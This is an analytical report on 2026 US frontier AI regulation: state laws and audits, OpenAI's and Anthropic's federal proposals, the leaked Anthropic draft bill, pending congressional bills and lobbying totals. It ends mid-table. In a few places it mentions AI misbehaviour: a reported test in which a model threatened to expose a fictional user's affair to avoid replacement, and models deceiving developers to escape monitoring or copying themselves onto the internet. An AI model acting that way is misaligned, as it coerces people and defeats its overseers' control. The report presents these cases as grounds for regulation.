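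SB 315 mostly follows the California and New York laws, but it is the first American frontier AI law to require an independent audit. Every year, an outside auditor must check whether a large developer has complied. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor gets unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and identifies any significant failures. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors must also describe how they handle conflicts of interest, which partly addresses the worry that they will go easy on the companies that pay them.

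TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, thought the audits were too limited. He said an auditor could confirm that a company had done everything in its framework, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world." Wisor's criticism is more serious than TechNet's, because checking a company against its own published promises takes some judgment, but far less than deciding whether its model is safe.

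### The Massachusetts texts

The Massachusetts Senate took up Wisor's problem in July 2026. Its version of an economic development bill would require outside organizations to assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least once every 120 days, whatever the developers' own frameworks said. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The bill would also require a yearly compliance review like the one in Illinois.

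Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared an Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He also said the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators feared.

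Evaluators need access and staff time, so a delay is possible. But Fowler's argument would be stronger if a developer had to wait for a favorable review before releasing a model. Ryan describes reviews at regular intervals, without that requirement.

The House had passed its own version of the bill 148 to 2, without any provisions on frontier AI. A conference committee of three senators and three representatives has been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. One of the senators, Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI provisions. On December 3 the House's chief negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said that legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills then in conference. According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, this bill dies if they don't agree on it by January 5, 2027. Governor Maura Healey would also have to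 accept the AI safeguards. She left them out of her original proposal and is trying to attract AI companies to the state.

| Measure | Coverage | Main duty or effect | Status in early December 2026 | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI warned Newsom against rules that might drive out start-ups, without naming the bill |
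| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Anthropic criticized the 2025 bill and supported the signed one; OpenAI sought California's terms and welcomed the result; Google and Meta lobbied on it |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers that publish safety and transparency reports | Limits their liability for critical harms unless they acted intentionally or recklessly | Proposed; the law Illinois enacted was SB 315 | OpenAI backed it; Anthropic opposed it |
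| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours, and a yearly independent audit | Signed; most of it takes effect January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit rules a year later | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |
| Massachusetts Senate text | Leading developers of frontier models | Independent evaluation of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days; yearly compliance review | In conference committee | Anthropic supports it; OpenAI and Google oppose it |
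| Massachusetts House text | No frontier AI provisions | None on frontier AI | In the same committee | OpenAI wants any state law to match Illinois's |

### OpenAI's case for matching laws

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism." Congress would normally set a national standard for the states to follow. Since it hasn't, OpenAI wants large states to pass laws similar enough to amount to one, which Congress can adopt later. Illinois legislators estimated that their state, California and New York make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so OpenAI may not need many more states.

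In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July 2026, Lehane says the laws should all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He argues that differing laws would confuse consumers, strain regulators and take money away from safety work. He wants federal experts, rather than the states, to handle national security risks and highly technical reviews because those experts have access to classified systems and can work closely with developers.

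The last point is persuasive, since a state would struggle to judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon.

But a standard that every state copies may stay weak while the models become more dangerous. Lehane told Bordelon that he had modeled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. Likewise, only state officials can enforce the main duties in the frontier AI laws. Lehane responds that the AI rules are relatively strong and should help win over a public that is turning against the technology.

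OpenAI's support for audits counts in its favor. Calvin, who had good reason to be suspicious of the company, told Politico that it had pleasantly surprised him. In an opinion piece in the Daily Herald, OpenAI praised Illinois for going further than most other states with its audits.

This also shows that OpenAI can accept a law that differs from California's. It therefore probably objects to the Massachusetts text more for its requirements than for its differences from other states' laws. A Massachusetts evaluator would publish an independent opinion on how dangerous a company's model is, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company has kept its commitments.

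OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, criticizes its state campaign for a different reason, seeing it as a way to protect established companies from competition. But Nair also reports that OpenAI was lobbying for national rules that would exempt start-ups and open-weight models, including many of its likely challengers.

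### Anthropic's case for stricter laws

Anthropic says the 2025 laws were a good start but may already be out of date. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED in 2026, "We think that transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. If each new state law is stricter than the last, developers everywhere have to keep up with the strictest one, because running a separate safety program for every state makes little sense.

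METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that outside evaluators find things a company's own reports leave out. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its framework might have missed the faster progress that METR found.

Fowler says that inconsistent laws don't make anyone safer and that "it just means confusion." That is true of laws that conflict, but the state laws passed so far mostly don't conflict. For example, a company that reports an incident to every state within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline.

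The more serious objection is that states may demand evaluations faster than anyone can do them well. There is no agreed standard for deciding when a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable, and a poor evaluation every four months could reassure the public without good reason. Frequent state evaluations could also draw scarce experts away from federal testing, as OpenAI warned in 2024. The Massachusetts text partly addresses this by assigning the work to outside organizations instead of state employees, but those organizations would still need enough qualified people. Stricter state laws may also prompt a federal response. Wilson Sonsini thinks Illinois's audit requirement leaves its law more open to a federal challenge than California's or New York's.

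Anthropic has not always supported the strictest bill either. Terms.Law describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which each state sets stricter rules than the last, but Clark criticized the strongest version of the RAISE Act. Anthropic also thinks that only the federal government should be able to block the release of an unsafe model, though Fernandez told WIRED that this was an evolving conversation.

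Other large developers have worked harder to prevent state safety laws than to shape them. In June 2025, lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing Congress for a moratorium on state AI legislation, according to a Financial Times report cited by Transformer.

### Jobs, data centers and children

Developers have worked hardest on state laws that deal with catastrophes. Voters more often worry about losing their jobs to AI, data centers in their communities and the effects of chatbots on children. WIRED found that the companies had put considerably less political effort into state laws on these subjects. Anthropic and several rivals have, however, promised that ordinary taxpayers won't have to pay for data centers, although a company can change a promise more easily than a law. Anthropic has also published proposals for dealing with job losses.

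Asked about the difference, Fernandez said Anthropic was "eager to engage with lawmakers" on other issues and was already talking to them in many states. Lehane wrote that states should keep experimenting with youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education. Neither explained why catastrophic risk had come first. Anthropic has warned about it since 2023, so its priorities are at least consistent. Cost may also play a part, because the large developers already had safety frameworks, whereas laws on data centers or children's use of chatbots could force them to pay more for power or change products that many people use.

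## What do developers ask Congress to enact?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to require outside testing of the most capable AI models. If a model does badly, OpenAI would let the developer decide whether to release it, while Anthropic says the government should be able to block its release. Both would also let a federal law override some state laws, but on different conditions. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to lawmakers, and safety advocates found it weaker than a bill already before the House.

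### OpenAI's changing view of government approval

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a federal agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also proposed audits by outside experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Microsoft published its own proposal for licensing highly capable models later that month. Google preferred that existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields and argued against a "Department of AI."

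Two years later, Altman seemed to reject his own proposal for a licensing agency. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval would harm the United States in the AI race. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous." The question was loaded, but licensing is a form of prior approval, and Altman didn't defend his proposal. That March, OpenAI had also asked the White House for a purely voluntary partnership on testing.

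In June 2026 OpenAI moved partway back toward its earlier position. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal law, would require a government evaluation before the most capable models are released, but would not let the government block a release. OpenAI said it wanted more oversight because of early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Each position also suited the officials OpenAI was addressing. Many senators wanted to regulate AI in 2023, Cruz did not in 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had frightened the administration into taking testing seriously again.

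### The 2025 fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for a moratorium, while Anthropic lobbied against it.

In a guest essay in The New York Times on June 5, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged lawmakers to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. His main objection was that the freeze would stop the states without putting a federal rule in their place. He described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being replaced. He argued that the public knew about the result only because Anthropic had chosen to publish it.

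Senators removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to campaign so openly against it, but probably didn't decide the outcome. Republican governors, most state attorneys general and child-safety groups also opposed the ban. A last-minute attempt to shorten it to five years failed when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support.

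Although Anthropic defended state regulation, Amodei wrote that October that he preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws and had proposed a federal transparency standard months earlier. By the next summer, Anthropic wanted Congress to enact much more than transparency rules in exchange for overriding state laws.

### The two frameworks of June 2026

OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2 and Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on June 10. Both companies were writing mainly for Congress.

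| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | "Large frontier developers" and the most capable models, without numbers | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Which risks? | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; progress towards recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that could make these worse |
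| Who evaluates? | CAISI before release, once it has the staff and equipment; a private auditor every year; assessors certified by CAISI from time to time | The developer, and at least one independent evaluator within six months of enactment; perhaps a government agency later |
| Can the government block a model? | No | Yes, by one of several possible methods |
| When must developers report incidents? | No deadline | Within 15 days |
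| Does it override state laws? | Yes, on the same frontier safety risks, once a comprehensive federal framework is in place | Only if Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and then narrowly |
| What about liability? | Developers stay accountable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor | Compliance gives no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability under state law |
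| What are the penalties? | "Enforceable consequences," unspecified | Civil penalties that grow with repeated violations and with global revenue |

Anthropic's compute threshold matches the European Union's. The spending test matters more because it would cover well-funded developers with little revenue, which California and New York laws mostly exempt. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicts that the thresholds will cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

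Anthropic (2026) also specifies much more about what companies must publish. A developer would issue a risk report at least every six months, covering its released models and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, question the developer and publish a review stating whether it agreed with the conclusions. METR already does similar reviews for Anthropic voluntarily, so Anthropic was asking for a rule that its rivals would find harder to meet at first.

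Alongside the framework, Anthropic released *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Amodei argues for going beyond transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. He saw transparency laws as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. He thinks that evidence now exists, above all from Mythos, and proposes to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The models would go through technical testing, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. He says still stricter rules may be necessary if models threaten humanity as a whole.

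Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance.

### Would either framework work?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a clause-by-clause commentary on OpenAI's blueprint. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) asks what it would take to carry out the blueprint, rather than why OpenAI wrote it. Her questions are just as useful for judging Anthropic's framework.

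OpenAI's proposal relies on tests for recursive self-improvement and loss of control, which have no agreed methods yet, and on a supply of qualified auditors that CAISI would have to help create. Khan worries that Congress would override state laws first, because that takes only a sentence of legislation. Building the federal system to replace them will take years, and in the meantime companies might face neither state nor federal rules.

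Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist," yet would require developers to engage a qualified evaluator within six months. It demands a stronger federal law than OpenAI does in exchange for preempting state law, but its condition is not clearly stricter about timing. Congress could "enact" a rigorous regime long before anyone was ready to run it. Both companies could fix this by asking that each state duty remain in force until its federal version is working.

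**Are the important terms defined?** OpenAI doesn't define "severe risk", although its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Khan points out that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Anthropic's framework does better here, using California's definition of catastrophic risk and listing four kinds of critical safety incident. One is the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, which California's final law left out. Another is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test for that behavior, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. But the framework also depends on evaluators recognizing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm," and it doesn't specify how to measure that risk.

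**What makes a developer obey?** Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to disclose the findings and explain its response, but it could still release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it was short of staff, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan objects that developers would be least constrained when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. She grants that OpenAI has a legitimate reason for not wanting a single government censor to decide what companies may release. But if a developer ignores the advice, the only pressures left are bad publicity and lawsuits, which can't undo a catastrophe.

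Anthropic offers Congress a choice of enforcement methods. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish its reports, used an unqualified evaluator, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or deployed models that an assessment found too dangerous. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Congress could also require the agency to go to court first and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic says lawmakers could start with a "lighter-touch model."

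Amodei's comparison with aircraft also suggests stricter rules than the framework contains. The FAA certifies a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. Anthropic asks developers to engage evaluators "regularly" but doesn't clearly require an outside evaluation before each release. OpenAI's proposal would require one but give the evaluators no power. A law that combined the timing of tests in OpenAI's proposal with the power to block in Anthropic's would be stronger than either.

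**Who chooses and pays the evaluator?** Under OpenAI's proposal, the yearly auditor would work for the company it audits. Khan thinks the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers in the United States. That might be faster than certifying a new private industry, and the assessors would already have access to classified information. Anthropic calls a government evaluator the ideal, at least in the long run. In the meantime, it suggests but does not require that agencies rate private evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random. A common fund would pay the evaluators, and developers couldn't choose a lenient one.

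Khan is also concerned about who writes the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies and to use measurements they supply. Khan writes that a "neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." CAISI can hardly do without the companies' expertise, so she wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

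Neither company's framework deals with privacy, discrimination or fraud. Anthropic would leave those subjects to the states, because it would have Congress preempt state law only for the specific functions that Congress takes over.

### The draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers

On October 16, 2026, Politico published the text of a draft federal bill and reported that Anthropic had been quietly circulating it on Capitol Hill. Anthropic confirmed the draft the same day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework and that Congress should act on these "sensible policies."

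Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
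- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models periodically. The developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
- Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could do so.
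- The law would override some state laws on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and incident reports.

The draft would also require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports to the Commerce Department and whistleblower protections. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

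The 72-hour rule is weaker than it sounds because the 72 hours begin only when the evaluator has finished. An evaluator who found something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment could lawfully wait until the end to report it, unless another provision required an earlier warning.

#### How it differs from the June framework

The draft follows the framework in outline, but where the framework gave Congress a choice, the draft mostly uses the option that protects developers. In June, Anthropic listed a lawsuit as one possible check on the agency, whereas the draft makes a lawsuit the only way to stop a model. Although the framework recommended exploring licenses for evaluators and suggested ratings and random assignment, the draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

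It also narrowed the grounds for action. The framework would have let an agency seek a ban on new releases when a developer skipped an evaluation or obstructed the evaluator. The draft lets Commerce ask for a suspension only when there is an imminent risk, which an evaluator without proper access might never find. The word "imminent" is also a problem for biological weapons. A model might give someone substantial help with a weapon that takes a year to build, and the developer could argue at release that the risk was not imminent.

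The two documents also differ on preemption. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Anthropic had told Congress in June not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law. By that standard, a bill that left out most of the framework's stronger options should not have overridden any state law.

#### How it differs from the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with Anthropic's draft. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws that govern frontier AI, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But only the FRONTIER Act has standards and licensing for evaluators. Bullock therefore worried, as with Illinois's audits, that competition would make evaluators lenient under Anthropic's draft.

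Anthropic's draft would also make it harder to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would not have to defer to either. The judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider how the public might suffer without a suspension, and said it made him "viscerally angry."

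Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But he considers it a much weaker bill overall, and particularly objects that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With many state laws gone, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. This is a strange choice for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be fully capable of improving itself within a year.

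Calvin argued that Anthropic's draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws lets officials block a release outright, so the draft's immediate effect would be limited. But it would prevent a state from passing a stronger law next year.

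#### Anthropic's defense

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X. He said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and that the draft didn't include everything the company hoped to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post at length and disputes most of it.

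He conceded most on preemption, where he said the wording was "not precise enough." Anthropic would make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft already protected state whistleblower laws and the right to sue under state common law. More broadly, he claimed that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's position in 2025, which favored a uniform national approach based on little more than transparency.

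Cimino argued that the power to block models is substantial and that officials could abuse it, so courts should apply a meaningful test. He compared it to the emergency powers in laws on workplace safety and dangerous chemicals, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent, so he would let the government suspend a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. Anthropic had suggested something similar in June, writing that emergency measures could take effect at once and lapse if a court did not uphold them. That approach answers both concerns fairly well, and it's unclear why the draft left it out.

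Cimino defended the thresholds on the grounds that they came from California law. The numbers do come from California's SB 53, but that law uses them to define the risks a company must plan for, and doesn't require those risks to be imminent. The draft would have used them to decide when the government may step in, which calls for a lower bar if anything. TechCrunch noted that the draft's risks were rather remote from the hacking by AI agents that had worried the industry that summer. None of the reported incidents had caused damage on the scale of the thresholds. But an incident that did little damage could still reveal a much larger risk, and the draft would have let Commerce act on a risk before anyone was hurt. Cimino said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds.

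Hashim and Mowshowitz both suspect that Anthropic was putting its business first. In June, the government had used an export directive to force two of the company's models offline, so Anthropic had reason to want a judge to review any further directive before it took effect. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the government could have issued the same directive under Anthropic's own bill. But if the draft's ban on suspensions by other agencies does cover export controls, it would have protected the company far more than he admitted.

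On December 7, Amodei gave a different account from the spokesperson's. He said he had not read the text, his team had gone beyond its intended task, and the company had made mistakes in the process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said some congressional offices had asked for the language. It is normal for a chief executive not to read legislative drafts written by staff, but that is a poor excuse here because the draft dealt with the power to block dangerous models, which Amodei had made the center of his own proposal four months earlier.

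### What Amodei asks for now

Amodei had already begun to ask for more than the June framework when the draft leaked. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that work on safety could keep up. On November 30 he turned this into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five elements:

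1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and again when they start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations that they license, would test the models.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
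5. Government and industry would together control the pace of frontier development.

Amodei would also let the government block the commercial release, training or internal use of frontier models through a defined administrative process. His outline addresses several objections to the October draft. Testers would have to be licensed or part of the government, and officials could act before a company released anything. Amodei doesn't require the government to sue first, though courts could presumably still review its decision.

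The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the first three elements but doubts that the outline would slow AI enough. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are medians from very uncertain forecasts. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China. Amodei says pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first.

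### The bills in Congress

The current House proposals began with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The draft provided for audits of the largest developers twice a year. It would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group immediately complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

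Obernolte and Trahan then reworked the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that depend on a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also let the government stop the deployment of risky models. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

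In the Senate, Cruz has been negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the majority leader, John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said the bill was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, and some safety groups want the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than the negotiators had planned.

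On September 16, advocacy groups including Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and Encode sent senators a letter listing their minimum demands. In the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), they ask for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states pass stricter rules. OpenAI's blueprint fails to meet at least the last demand, because it would replace state laws on frontier risks. Anthropic's October draft fails to meet that demand and the one for binding government standards.

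Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time given how quickly models are improving.

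| Proposal | Power over a dangerous model | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Mainly disclosure and audits | Freezes laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| FRONTIER Act | Government may block it | The July text overrides many frontier AI laws; the revised text keeps stronger ones | Introduced in the House on July 23 and since revised; not passed |
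| Senate bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Keeps stronger ones | Announced in the Senate; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government may block it and limit the growth of capabilities | Keeps stronger ones | Discussion draft |

Anthropic's November outline is closest to the SAFE AI Act, particularly on embedded evaluators and limits on pace. OpenAI's blueprint can't be reconciled with the MONITOR Act, although Schiff is proposing much the same thing in that bill as Altman did in 2023. The blueprint also conflicts with the other bills that would let the government block a model. OpenAI and Anthropic could both support the bills' provisions on audits, security and incident reports, which overlap with laws they have already backed in Illinois.

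Google, Meta and Microsoft have been clearer about wanting Congress to remove differing state laws than about what it should require. Google has proposed a standards body, which would be weaker than a regulator that can block its models. Google and Meta have already agreed to hire outside auditors, so a law requiring audits would now cost them less. Microsoft's 2023 proposal went further than either company's and would fit the MONITOR Act, but Microsoft made it in a very different political climate. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI joined the calls for more oversight in September without endorsing any of these bills.

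Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

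## How much do developers spend on lobbying and elections?

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Both were company records, but Meta spent $5.99 million. Election spending is much larger, and a lot of it comes from investors and executives rather than the companies. AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional races, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost.

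### What the filings count

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists must report every quarter roughly what it spent trying to influence Congress and the executive branch. The total includes staff pay and fees to outside lobbying firms. It must also list the subjects it lobbied on and the agencies it lobbied, but it doesn't have to say which side it took. It also doesn't have to divide the money among subjects, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* points out.

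These reports leave out state lobbying, which has its own disclosure rules, so the federal totals include little of the spending on the campaigns over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They also leave out grants to think tanks and most advertising. The law exempts testimony at hearings and replies to an agency's public request for comments, such as the companies' 2025 submissions to the White House. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying need not register, so a chief executive can meet many senators without being listed as a lobbyist. Some advice also goes unreported. The lobbying firm Forbes Tate helped the AI defense company TurbineOne with its messaging but did not register to lobby for it, so nobody had to disclose the fees.

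Anthropic began lobbying in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since been opening offices in Washington and hiring lobbyists, according to AI Directory's summary of a New York Times report. OpenAI also hired former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon, Fortune reported in November. Older companies employ far more lobbyists. Alphabet and Meta accounted for 174 of the 307 lobbyists that six companies employed in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

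### What the companies lobbied on

Anthropic's lobbying filings for the first quarter of 2026 reflect its dispute with the Pentagon. They list military procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy," according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). They also list export controls, energy infrastructure and permits.

In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the main subjects. The company also lobbied on AI in health care and on funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy.

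Google, Meta and Microsoft lobby on many issues besides AI, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI policy. Google's issues include online advertising and piracy (Axios, 2025). *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) mentions content moderation and digital taxes as issues for the large technology companies generally. By contrast, most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying concerns AI in some way. Nvidia lobbied on changes to the export rules for its chips.

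AI labs also lobbied on antitrust in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Antitrust law could affect any agreement among rivals to slow down, which Amodei had called for that September, but the companies have many other reasons to care about it.

### How much they spent

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. Their combined total was less than half of what Meta spent in the same period. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, according to the Project On Government Oversight's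 *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy newsletter, has early 2026 figures for Microsoft and Nvidia.

Federal lobbying, in millions of dollars:

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 8.0 | — | — | — | Axios |
| Q2 2025 | about 0.9 | about 0.6 | 5.8 | 3.2 | — | — | Axios, Stan |
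| Q3 2025 | 1.18 | — | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | — | Axios, Washington Examiner |
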